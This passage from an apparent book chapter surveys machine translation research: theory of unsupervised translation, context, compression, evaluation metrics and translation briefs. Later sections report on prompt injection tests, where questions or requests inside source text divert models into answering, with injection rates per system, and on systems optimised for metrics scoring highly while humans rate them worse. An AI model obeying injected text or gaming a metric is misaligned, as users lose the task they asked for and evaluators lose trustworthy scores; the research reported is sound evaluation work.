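Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the source texts, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is a proposed translation, and $\rho$ is its plausibility, which a language model could estimate. For instance, GPT-3 assigned a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the likelihood of one nursing from its father.

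A small example matches Welsh sentences about which animals eat which with English ones. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd siarc eog" and "bwytaodd eog bennog". The English ones are "sharks eat sharks", "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small crustaceans). Only one sentence in each language repeats an animal name, so "siarc" must mean shark. It follows from the other sentences that "eog" is salmon and "bennog" is herring.

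Without the sentences about sharks eating sharks, the puzzle has more than one solution. The Welsh chain of three animals could then be shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea. Both readings turn every Welsh sentence into a true English sentence.

For random networks of facts like these, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability the error is at most of the order of

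$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}.$$

The source language can refer to $r$ things and the target language to $n$. The average number of facts about each thing is $d$, and $\alpha$ measures how closely the facts in the two languages match. More source text shrinks the second term but not the first, so if the languages have little in common or the facts are sparse, some ambiguity can remain no matter how much whale song researchers record.

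A second theorem makes no assumption about the structure of the source language. In that model, some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and a translator that produces nonsense must be wrong. The error is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln |\Theta|}{\alpha \min(m, |T|)},$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of translators in the family, $|T|$ is roughly the number of different texts in the source language, and $\alpha$ is now the share of texts that are nonsense. Squaring the number of possible translators doubles the bound.

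Both groups favour a small set of candidates but limit it in different ways. Galanti and colleagues limit the depth of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues limit the number of bits needed to specify a translator, and also require a source language rich enough to expose the wrong translators. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems assume that the family contains the correct translator, which too tight a limit would exclude. They tested their results only on artificial languages, one of them with nine or ten things to talk about, and describe the work as a first step.

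*When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020) traces failures of unsupervised translation to dissimilar languages and to text collections on different subjects. Many languages that lack sentence pairs face these problems, so the method tends to fail where people need it most. There was already a hint of the problem with dissimilar languages in the 2017 results, where three rounds of training on news more than doubled the English-to-French score but raised the German-to-English score only from 10.8 to 13.3.

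### One sentence at a time

Most of the systems described so far translate each sentence separately. This saves memory and suits a corpus of sentence pairs, but it makes some translations impossible to get right.

The French translation of "It was too low" depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. If the previous sentence mentioned an offer ("une offre"), the translation is "Elle était trop basse". If it mentioned a price ("un prix"), it is "Il était trop bas". A system that receives only "It was too low" has the same input in both cases, so it has to give the same output unless it chooses at random. A larger network or a bigger corpus wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the previous sentence.

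Here the document shows what "it" refers to, whereas the text in the Turkish example might never reveal the doctor's gender. The human translators who produced the corpus used that information to choose between "elle" and "il". When developers cut the corpus into sentence pairs, they keep the chosen pronoun but discard the context that explains it. Training then rewards the network for predicting the pronoun from how often each form occurs with the remaining words. This changes the task from working out what "it" refers to into predicting which gender is more common. Raters who see one sentence at a time lack the same context, so they can't catch the mistake.

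Goldwasser and colleagues note that translation can often proceed one paragraph at a time, whereas writing realistic text requires coherence between paragraphs. A paragraph gives enough context to interpret most pronouns, though a technical term may still need the same translation fifty pages later. Language models have largely removed the old limit on how much text a system can consider at once. PaLM's training passages already had room for dozens of sentences. But someone still has to decide how much of a document to supply, and a user who pastes in a single sentence leaves the model without the surrounding context.

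### What a smaller network gives up

Compression shrinks a trained network so it can run on cheaper hardware, for example by deleting parameters close to zero or storing each parameter less precisely. *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (2022) examines the effect on M2M-100, a translation model with nearly 12 billion parameters that covers more than 10,000 language directions.

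Compression lowered the average BLEU score only slightly, but quality dropped significantly for languages with little training data and improved for some with a moderate amount. Compression also worsened gender bias, even in languages with plenty of data.

An average can hide this kind of loss. If a model covers 100 directions and compression cuts the score from 20 to 10 in five of them, the average falls by only half a point. A developer looking at that average would conclude that the smaller model does the same job slightly less well, even though it has nearly stopped working for speakers of the five languages. The study used a single model, on the assumption that such biases come mainly from the training data and not from the network's design, so compression may affect other models differently.

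### Translating before the sentence ends

An interpreter at a live event can't wait for every sentence to end before translating it. In *STACL*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained translation models to work under the same constraint, using a rule called wait-k. The model reads $k$ source words, writes its first word, and then alternates between reading one word and writing one. It therefore writes word $t$ after reading $k + t - 1$ source words.

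German often puts the main verb last, as in "Der Präsident hat den Vorschlag gestern Abend abgelehnt" (the president rejected the proposal last night). With a delay of $k = 3$ words, the system has to produce its third English word, the verb, after reading five German words. By then it has read that the president has done something to the proposal, but "abgelehnt" (rejected) is the eighth word. To read the verb in time, the system would need a delay of at least six words in this eight-word sentence.

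The system therefore has to predict the verb. If presidents in the training text usually accept proposals, "accepted" is the best prediction, and the listener hears the opposite of what happened. Under this rule, the network has to work out both what the speaker has said and what the speaker will probably say next.

Ma and colleagues deliberately trained the network to anticipate by keeping the delay in place during training, rather than cutting off the input of an ordinary translator. They report reasonable quality compared with full-sentence translation, in both directions, for English–Chinese and English–German. The setting $k$ determines how much the system may guess.

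### Does efficiency keep a translator on task?

Drexler expects resource limits to help keep AI systems focused on their tasks. His 2019 report claims that optimising a translator for both quality and efficiency "would focus computation solely on" applying its knowledge to translation. He compares this with engineering, where a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't set a speed record. Abilities that a task doesn't need take resources to build and run, so an optimiser that accounts for efficiency will leave them out. An efficient translation system, he writes, will never plan a route for a vehicle. He takes the same view of systems that develop other AI systems, which he says would have no spare time "to daydream about world domination".

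Drexler (2015) had already suggested this idea before the report. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* proposed having an advanced AI system rewrite another as compactly as possible while preserving its ability to learn. Plans about the outside world take up space, so compression would tend to remove them, including any that nobody could find or understand. Drexler was more cautious about specialised systems, and conceded that it would sometimes be hard to judge how far optimisation had narrowed them.

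The experiments with unpaired data give the argument some support, because a small network had fewer ways to pass the developers' tests without doing what they wanted, and adding layers allowed unintended solutions. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that dedicated translators are usually much smaller than general language models. They compare a leading multilingual translator, which has 5 billion parameters, with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They say translators can be smaller because they don't need to know, for example, that calves nurse from their mothers. Bar-Hillel's toy box example shows that a translator does sometimes need this kind of knowledge, such as which objects fit inside which.

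When an objective penalises resource use, optimisation removes whatever adds too little to the score, which can include parts of the intended task. M2M-100 was meant to translate rarer languages, but compression damaged those languages most while hardly changing the average. Translating one sentence at a time and copying the input also save resources. Developers can prevent these shortcuts by giving rare languages more weight, testing pronouns across sentences and penalising copies, but they have to know in advance what might be lost. Drexler partly allows for this by requiring the objective to penalise unintended effects as well as resource use, though developers then have to specify those penalties correctly too.

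General language models are a harder test of Drexler's argument. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes a shift from systems that developers optimise for translation from the start to models that acquire it as one of many abilities. Such a model can translate a paragraph and also plan a car journey. This doesn't strictly refute Drexler, because nobody optimised the model for translation at the lowest cost, but it shows that developers may have good economic reasons not to. They can spread the cost of one large model over thousands of uses, so abilities that are irrelevant to translation are worth their cost in other uses.

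Removing those abilities might not save much, because translating and answering questions can share most of a network. Drexler himself says that a good translator needs broad knowledge, and much of what a model needs to translate a chemistry textbook would also help it answer questions about chemistry.

Drexler notes, however, that the costs in the objective need not match market prices. A developer who wants a system that can do little except translate could set the costs of size and computation artificially high and accept some loss of quality. His efficiency argument is stronger as advice to such a developer than as a prediction of what competition will produce.

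## Quality scores and human judgement as the working definition

A developer who trades quality against cost needs a number for quality. Teams usually build several versions of a translation system, score each one on a test set and keep the one with the highest score. A version that scores lower than it deserves never reaches users, so the test helps define the task even when nobody trains the system on the score.

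### Counting shared words

For much of the 2000s and 2010s that number was BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published in 2002. BLEU counts how many of an output's words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference translation. With $p_n$ for the share of $n$-word runs that match, $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for the length of the reference,

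$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

which developers usually multiply by 100. The first factor penalises outputs shorter than the reference, because a system could otherwise output only the few words it was sure of. A word also earns credit no more often than it appears in the reference. Against "The cat sat on the mat", an output that repeats "the" six times matches two words out of six.

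Three other outputs get these scores against the same reference, ignoring capital letters:

| Output | Words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the hat | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 76 |
| Sat on the mat | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 61 |
| A cat was sitting on the mat | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

The first output's four fractions multiply to one third, and the fourth root of that is 0.76. The fragment matches perfectly and loses points only for its length. The one acceptable translation scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference, which makes the whole product zero.

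BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets. The program adds up the matches over thousands of sentences before multiplying, so zeros are rare and unlucky wordings partly cancel out. But if one system paraphrases more often than the others, BLEU will underrate it, and a larger test set won't remove that bias.

### Learning the score from people

COMET, which Ricardo Rei and colleagues at the translation company Unbabel introduced in 2020, replaces the counting rule with a trained network. A multilingual language model turns the source $s$, the output $h$ and the reference $r$ into vectors. A smaller network compares the vectors and predicts the rating $q$ that a person would give. Training minimises the average squared error over $N$ rated translations:

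$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(q_i - f(s_i, h_i, r_i)\bigr)^2$$

A metric of this kind can learn that "was sitting" is close in meaning to "sat" and that "hat" and "mat" mean different things. Some related metrics, such as CometKiwi, need no reference translation, so they can score a translation of any text. Google's MetricX family works similarly and includes versions with and without references.

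Learned metrics also have weaknesses. In 2022 Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich examined the translations that COMET scored highest among many candidates and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Unfamiliar subjects are also a problem. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics on chemical texts, a field new to the metrics, while human annotators reached 0.96. They recommend always comparing the two figures, since 0.8 would be excellent in a field where people agree no better than that.

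### Whose ratings count

COMET is trained to predict human ratings, so it matters who the raters were and what they could see. In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed human parity for a system that translated Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no significant difference between people's scores for the system's translations and for human ones. The test texts came from WMT, an annual campaign in which research groups translate the same new material and the organisers compare the results. Bilingual crowd workers rated one sentence at a time from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and a newly commissioned human translation both averaged about 69.

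Under this definition, parity is easier to reach with a weaker test, because careless ratings or too few ratings make real differences harder to detect.

Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk retested the same system. They hired professional translators as raters, kept only articles originally written in Chinese, and asked the raters to choose between the machine translation and the human one. When judging the adequacy of single sentences, the raters preferred the machine translation in 50% of cases and the human one in 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When judging the adequacy of whole documents, they preferred the machine translation in 37% of cases and the human one in 52%. For fluency, they preferred the human translation in both settings.

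The system didn't change, so its parity with human translators depended on how much text the judges saw. In one article, it translated the name of a phone service three different ways, and a rater who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is an attempt to make human judgement more systematic. Professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text, assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rate it major or minor. A formula adds up the penalties, so lower scores are better. A major error usually adds 5 points and most minor errors add 1. The Polish leaflet in which "children under 16" became "young children" would get 5 points for that mistake, and a minor error such as a clumsy phrase would bring the total to 6.

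In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google applied MQM to human and machine translations from the 2020 WMT campaign. Professional translators with access to the full documents annotated more than 100,000 segments of English–German and Chinese–English translation. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from WMT's crowdsourced ranking and put the human translations clearly ahead of the machine translations. The crowd ratings correlated poorly with the professionals' MQM ratings, and some learned metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

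Professionals also disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, which is still significantly better than with older rating methods.

Institutions have sometimes chosen judges to suit the technology. According to Mitchell, the American defence research agency DARPA designed its evaluations in the early 1990s to bypass professional translators, whose standards were too high for experimental systems. George Doddington, who headed the programme, argued that people in the loop made it harder to see differences between algorithms, which is a fair point for a research programme. Kenneth Church and Eduard Hovy were blunter, advising developers to find an application where the system would do well in the evaluation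 even if its translations were poor.

### Training on the score

Once a program can score translations, developers can train a system to raise the score. Google's translation group tried this in 2016. After ordinary maximum-likelihood training, they continued with reinforcement learning, which generates outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For a source $x$ with reference $y^*$, the quantity to increase is the expected reward

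$$\sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(y, y^*).$$

The group combined this with the ordinary objective. Their reward $r$ was a score similar to BLEU but suited to single sentences. It counts all matching runs of one to four words and divides by the total number of runs of those lengths in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. The reward therefore favours "The cat sat on the hat", which gets 14/18, or 0.78, over "A cat was sitting on the mat", which gets 7/22, or 0.32.

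On English-to-French news, the extra training raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, and the system's average was 4.46 before the extra training and 4.44 after, compared with 4.82 for human translations. Google's researchers offered several explanations: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what people mean by quality. The experiment doesn't show which of these apply. It shows a gain in the metric without a visible gain in quality or any clear harm.

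### Choosing outputs by the score

A developer can also use the metric to choose among the network's outputs without changing the network. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system picks the candidate that the metric rates as most similar to the other candidates. With a metric that needs no reference, it can pick the candidate with the best score.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested both methods on Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. For each source text they drew 128 translations from the model, let one metric choose, and then scored the winner with many metrics. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the likeliest token at each step. The averages over 14 translation directions include these:

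| How the system chose its output | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | Sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 26.4 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 18.1 |
| Chosen by XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 18.5 |

Each metric was highest on the outputs selected with it. The two learned metrics also gave high scores to each other's selections, while BLEU fell by about 8 points. These figures alone don't show whether BLEU or the learned metrics are right, because BLEU penalizes good paraphrases.

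Professional raters marked errors in translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs, with the same rater handling every version of a segment. Translations chosen by a single metric were not generally better than those from greedy decoding. In four cases they were significantly worse, including Chinese-to-English translations chosen by MetricX, even though other learned metrics had scored these outputs as significantly better.

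In one Chinese passage, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET both selected an English version in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet". This is fluent but invented, and the human rater gave the translation 10 penalty points for accuracy errors. The greedy version was slightly awkward but had no accuracy errors. MetricX still scored the wrong version 0.26 and the greedy one 0.66, where lower is better.

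Earlier studies had found that people do prefer outputs chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency and style, which recent language models already have, so the loss of accuracy now outweighs them. This is still a hypothesis, and their study used only one model and one rater per translation. They got better results by ranking the 128 candidates with many metrics and choosing the one with the best average rank. Human raters scored these translations significantly higher than those from greedy decoding. The metrics have different biases, so a candidate that scores well because of one metric's biases tends to score badly on the others.

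Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues call the general problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025). A metric normally scores $h(x)$, the system's translation of $x$. If developers have used the metric to build the system or pick its outputs, the translation also depends on the metric, so the score partly reflects the metric's own influence.

Pombal and colleagues measured a mild form of interference by using metrics to select training data. With each of three metrics, they selected the 80,000 highest-scoring sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, then trained a small language model on each set and another on a random set. For English to Chinese, on each of these metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored best. But the models trained on filtered sets also outscored the one trained on the random set on most of the metrics, including BLEU, so at least part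 of the improvement was probably real. Interference mainly made it hard to tell which filter was best.

Choosing outputs directly distorted the scores more. When minimum Bayes risk decoding used COMET to choose among 20 candidates, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while the score from BLEURT, another learned metric, fell from 72.9 to 72.6. Choosing with BLEURT instead raised the BLEURT score to 74.3 and slightly lowered the COMET score. In the other three translation directions tested, however, outputs chosen with one learned metric also scored well on another. This agreement is more worrying, because developers commonly guard against bias by optimising one metric and reporting another. Learned metrics share much of their training data and design, so the second may have the same errors as the first.

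### The 2025 campaign

WMT's 2025 results show how using metrics as rewards can affect a public ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, first with a combination of automatic metrics and then, for 16 language pairs, with human raters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) published the automatic scores in August and warned that they might favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. It said the human ranking would replace them.

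The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all these pairs except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards, the metric XCOMET-XXL and a language model prompted to grade translations. The automatic ranking for most pairs included a smaller version of XCOMET and two graders prompted in much the same way. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with another system in each of four directions. The best possible automatic rank score is 1, and human scores run from 0 to 100.

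| Translation from English into | System | Automatic rank score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 88.2 |
| | Algharb | 4.2 | 88.4 |
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 79.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 63.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |

The Arabic result is an extreme case of off-target translation. The task was to translate into Egyptian Arabic, but many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Kocmi and colleagues point out that metrics that don't use reference translations usually aren't given the requested language as an input. Such a metric can give a high score to a fluent translation into the wrong variety of Arabic, and a system trained on it doesn't learn to distinguish the two.

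The gap is smaller in the other rows. Human judges also rated Shy-hunyuan-MT highly, and it won ten language pairs in the track that restricts how entrants may build their systems. Nobody entered a copy of it trained without metric rewards, so the campaign can't show whether the rewards made its translations worse or only inflated its scores. Kocmi and colleagues say the rewards may explain the gap, and they saw similar drops in other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or selection.

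The organisers also used automatic scores to choose which systems the human raters saw. For each language pair they picked about 18 systems by automatic rank, with some places reserved for the restricted track, so the raters might never see a system that the metrics underrated. WMT (2026) again announced a human evaluation for 2026. The findings are due at the conference in Budapest at the end of October, and the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists them as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

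Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, whereas in 2020 humans had a clear lead. Kocmi and colleagues warn, however, that WMT's translations don't get the editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. The rating method also matters, because most raters in 2025 marked errors before giving each passage an overall score, and marking errors gives no credit for a brilliant phrase. A researcher who reread 40 of the English–Serbian documents also marked passages that were exceptionally natural. These made up 5.7% of the words from a system in the middle of the official ranking, compared with 4.2% for the human translator and about 3.5% for the winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mid-ranked system also made many grammatical errors, so its low rank may well be fair, but a reader of novels might weigh naturalness and grammar differently.

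### Language models as judges

Developers are now replacing metrics like COMET with general language models. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and that strong language models judge translations better. Cohere therefore graded its translations with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored adequacy and fluency separately, without a reference translation.

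Language models also select translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for 23 translation directions in which a model writes a series of candidates, each meant to refine the last. Other models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the candidate with the most votes is selected. On the 2025 test material, pairwise comparison clearly outperformed scoring each candidate separately.

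Even a better judge can still give misleading scores when it grades translations it selected itself. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model built for grading, to choose among Chinese-to-English translations. The average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and the character-based chrF score from 49.8 to 47.0. Newer judges may be harder to exploit, but checking that requires human ratings of the outputs they select.

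The preferences of such judges can also be hard to interpret. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked systems in 21 language pairs. Its scores for the human entries fit two explanations, and the scores alone can't show which is right. The judge may favour polished work over first drafts, or it may favour translations that people made by correcting machine output, because these stay closer to the structure of the source. If the second explanation is right, a translator who did the job well by rephrasing freely would lose marks.

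### Whether a metric is a formal specification

Translation metrics, which developers use every day, qualify as formal specifications under the definition used for sorting. BLEU with a fixed set of references is a formula, and a program can check without human help whether a translation scores at least 30. COMET takes much longer to write down, but its parameters are fixed numbers, and the same translation gets the same score each time.

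These programs define the task as getting a high score. BLEU measures overlap with one translator's wording, and COMET predicts the ratings that certain people would give. Neither has a natural pass mark, so developers use them to compare systems and seldom to declare a translation correct. A learned metric consists of millions of parameters, so nobody can check it by reading it, as people can with the clauses for sorting.

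A metric can therefore be checked only by comparing its scores with human ratings, and the result holds only for translations similar to those people rated. Optimising for the metric produces different translations, selected because they score highly. A metric can thus rank ordinary systems reliably but fail as a target, just as sample questions stop measuring knowledge once pupils have memorised them.

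WMT treats the automatic metric as a substitute for human judgement. The automatic ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for translation into Egyptian Arabic, but human raters corrected that result, and the organisers called the automatic scores biased. Neither would make sense if the automatic ranking defined good translation.

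## Specifying a task in ordinary language

A dedicated translation system needs no instructions, because its developers trained it only to translate. A general language model can also summarise a text, correct it or reply to it, so the user has to name the task. The user's typed instruction therefore supplies part of the specification that developers previously built into the system.

### What an instruction leaves to training

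The instruction "translate into German for a child" specifies only a language and a reader. The word "translate" has to convey that the German should keep the meaning, cover the whole text and come without comments, and that a question should be translated rather than answered. The model learned what the word covers from its training text and from fine-tuning, where a few dozen sentence pairs can be enough.

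An instruction to translate "for a child" leaves even more open. "You should wash your hands before dinner" becomes "Sie sollten sich vor dem Abendessen die Hände waschen" for an adult stranger and "Du solltest dir vor dem Abendessen die Hände waschen" for a child. The user didn't ask for "du" and may not know the word, so the model has to infer the right pronoun from how Germans talk to children. It also has to guess the child's age and whether to simplify a passage that a six-year-old couldn't follow.

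Translators call a fuller set of instructions a brief. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) traces the idea to Christiane Nord, for whom a brief covers the purpose, audience and conditions of a translation.

### What a brief changes

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, measured how much a brief helps machine translation. They had several of Google's open Gemma models translate 504 English items into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without a brief of a sentence or two about the audience, tone and purpose. Another language model gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for keeping the meaning and one for "adaptedness", or how well it suited the stated purpose.

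The adaptedness score reflects faults that the meaning score does not. A native speaker gave one Khmer translation 100 for meaning but 50 for adaptedness, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

For models with 12 billion parameters or more, the brief raised adaptedness by 10.2 points on average and the meaning score by 2.6. For a sarcastic chat message between friends, "I am glad that you agree", a model used the formal French "vous" without the brief and wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement" with it. The gain was 16.5 points for conversation but only 2.5 for how-to articles, probably because a model's default style already suits instructional writing.

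The judge always saw the brief, even when the translator hadn't, so a translation made without it could lose points for ignoring facts that nobody had supplied. The gain in adaptedness is therefore a weaker measure of skill, but it is a fair measure of how much the source text leaves out. The judge also agreed with human raters less on adaptedness than on meaning, especially for Khmer and Ukrainian.

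Examples conveyed the same information less effectively than the brief. With the 12-billion-parameter model, average adaptedness was 74.2 without help, 77.1 with five similar sample translations and 85.4 with the brief. Showing the model the surrounding paragraph lowered the score to 71.8. But when Merx and colleagues asked two larger models to read the paragraph, write their own brief and then translate, the gains were 71% and 80% of those from the human-edited brief. The paragraph contained much of the necessary information, but the models used it better after writing it out as a brief.

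Most of the benefit of a brief came from its description of the situation ("this is a conversation between friends"). Direct orders such as "use an informal tone" added less. A description lets the model apply each language's own customs. Given a brief in which a writer was addressing strangers online, models used informal pronouns in German and formal verbs in Japanese.

Scores on two standard metrics, XCOMET and a character-based metric, fell when the model received a brief, although the judge's scores rose. For 21 to 50% of all conversation and social media items, depending on the language and the kind of text, the judge scored the translation made with a brief higher, while XCOMET scored the one made without it higher. A developer who picked outputs by XCOMET would therefore often pick the translation that did not follow the user's instructions.

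A much smaller test with human raters had a similar result. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a translation brief that named the audience, publication and register (level of formality) produced the best Spanish-to-Chinese translation of each of the four news texts tested. The language of the prompt made no meaningful difference.

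### Translating a question or answering it

A dedicated translation system treats all its input as text to translate, but a language model receives the instruction and the source text in the same string and must distinguish them. If the source text contains a question or a request, the model may respond to it instead of translating it. Researchers use the term "prompt injection" for cases where text in the input diverts a model from its user's task.

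In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested systems from that year's WMT campaign. When the input was a plain question, a language model grader classified the output as an answer 6% of the time for general language models, 6% for language models tuned for translation and 7% for commercial online services. These figures are probably too high. Nearly every output from the online services ended in a question mark, so the grader must have mistaken some translations for answers.

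The differences were larger when the researchers tried to divert the systems. In one of five such tests, general models answered 46% of the time, translation-tuned models 26% and online services 14%. The gap between general and tuned models was smaller in the other four tests.

Cohere, a company that sells language models, published more recent rates. The table comes from *Command A Translate*, by Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues (2025), who built the first two systems in it. Quality is an XCOMET score averaged over 23 languages.

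| System | Built for translation | Quality | Injection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Translation | Yes | 84.9 | 4.8 |
| Command A Translate | Yes | 83.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 82.9 | 29.5 |
| Google Translate | Yes | 82.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 82.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 82.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 82.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepL Pro | Yes | 81.6 | 0.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | No | 80.4 | 35.5 |
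| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 80.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | 80.0 | 7.2 |

Training for translation seems to help models resist injected instructions, but general models can resist them without it, since GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest injection rates. Translation quality does not reliably predict resistance. DeepSeek V3 translated slightly better than either of those models, but its injection rate was about 150 times as high. Deep Translation runs the Command A Translate model through several steps, which raised both its translation quality and its injection rate.

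The effect of model size also varies. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some model families the larger versions did worse. Merx and colleagues found that larger models did better, at least among small models. Adding a brief raised their 4-billion-parameter model's rate of outright failure on Javanese items from 7.0% to 45.5%. Usually it wrote in the wrong language, such as Indonesian, but sometimes it answered a question instead of translating it. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter models failed less than 0.6% of the time. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the 27-billion-parameter model's translations, its failure rate in Javanese fell to 4.0%, so it had enough capacity but lacked the right training.

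Models may fail in this way because they never properly start the task. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) describes features, which are patterns in a language model's internal numbers, that act as a signal to begin translating in any language. Amplifying one of these features cut the rate of hallucinations (outputs with no basis in the source) from 19.15% to 10.42% for English to Chinese. It also made the models more likely to begin with a label such as "Translation:". The prompt was the same with and without amplification, so the words of an instruction don't determine the task until training has connected them to the right behaviour.

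### Explicit and implicit constraints

In a position paper of July 2026, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, give a formal account of what a request leaves unsaid. They describe a task $T$ by three things: the set $M$ of all possible outputs, the constraints $C_{\text{exp}}$ that the user states, and the constraints $C_{\text{imp}}$ that the user expects but doesn't state. A constraint $c$ gives 1 for an output that satisfies it and 0 for any other. The acceptable outputs are those that satisfy every constraint of either kind:

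$$[\![T]\!] = \{\, y \in M : c(y) = 1 \text{ for all } c \in C_{\text{exp}} \cup C_{\text{imp}} \,\}$$

For "translate into German for a child", $M$ could be all possible texts. The explicit constraints are that the output is in German and suits a child. Keeping the meaning and using "du" are implicit constraints, and an output that violates either one is a failure even though the user never mentioned them. The user may also leave some choices unconstrained on purpose, such as whether to translate "Saturday" as "Samstag" or "Sonnabend".

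Users don't always know their implicit constraints in advance. Someone may realize they dislike exclamation marks only after seeing ten of them. Wagner and colleagues cite a study in which users of the image generator Midjourney wrote longer and more complex prompts over successive attempts.

The position paper then examines when describing the output takes more words than producing it. Its central quantity, specificity ($\sigma$), is the least information an acceptable output can carry about the one the user had in mind. If all outputs are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible outputs to acceptable ones. With 1,024 possible outputs and 64 acceptable ones, $\sigma = \log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If only one output is acceptable, $\sigma$ is 10 bits.

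A description in ordinary language costs at least $\sigma + \Delta$ bits. The translation gap $\Delta$ is the extra cost of describing one narrow kind of thing in a language that people use for everything. Writing the output directly in its own format costs $H + R$, where $H$ is the information in a complete output and $R$ is the redundancy of the format. The two costs are equal at

$$\sigma^* = H + R - \Delta.$$

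Ordinary language can be shorter than direct specification only below this threshold, and even there it need not be. If $H$ is 10 bits, $R$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is 3, the threshold is 8 bits, so direct specification is at least as short when four or fewer of the 1,024 outputs are acceptable.

A colour image of 250 by 250 pixels can take $2^{1{,}500{,}000}$ forms. A character from an alphabet of 32 carries 5 bits, so specifying one arbitrary image would take 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. "Dogs with a grass background" works for someone who would accept any of millions of pictures, but an artist with one exact picture in mind would do better to draw it.

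The formula penalizes vague requests too heavily. It applies the full gap $\Delta$ even when $\sigma$ is zero, where any output will do and an empty message would be enough. The argument is more convincing for very exact requests, so there is probably a crossover, but the formula may misplace it.

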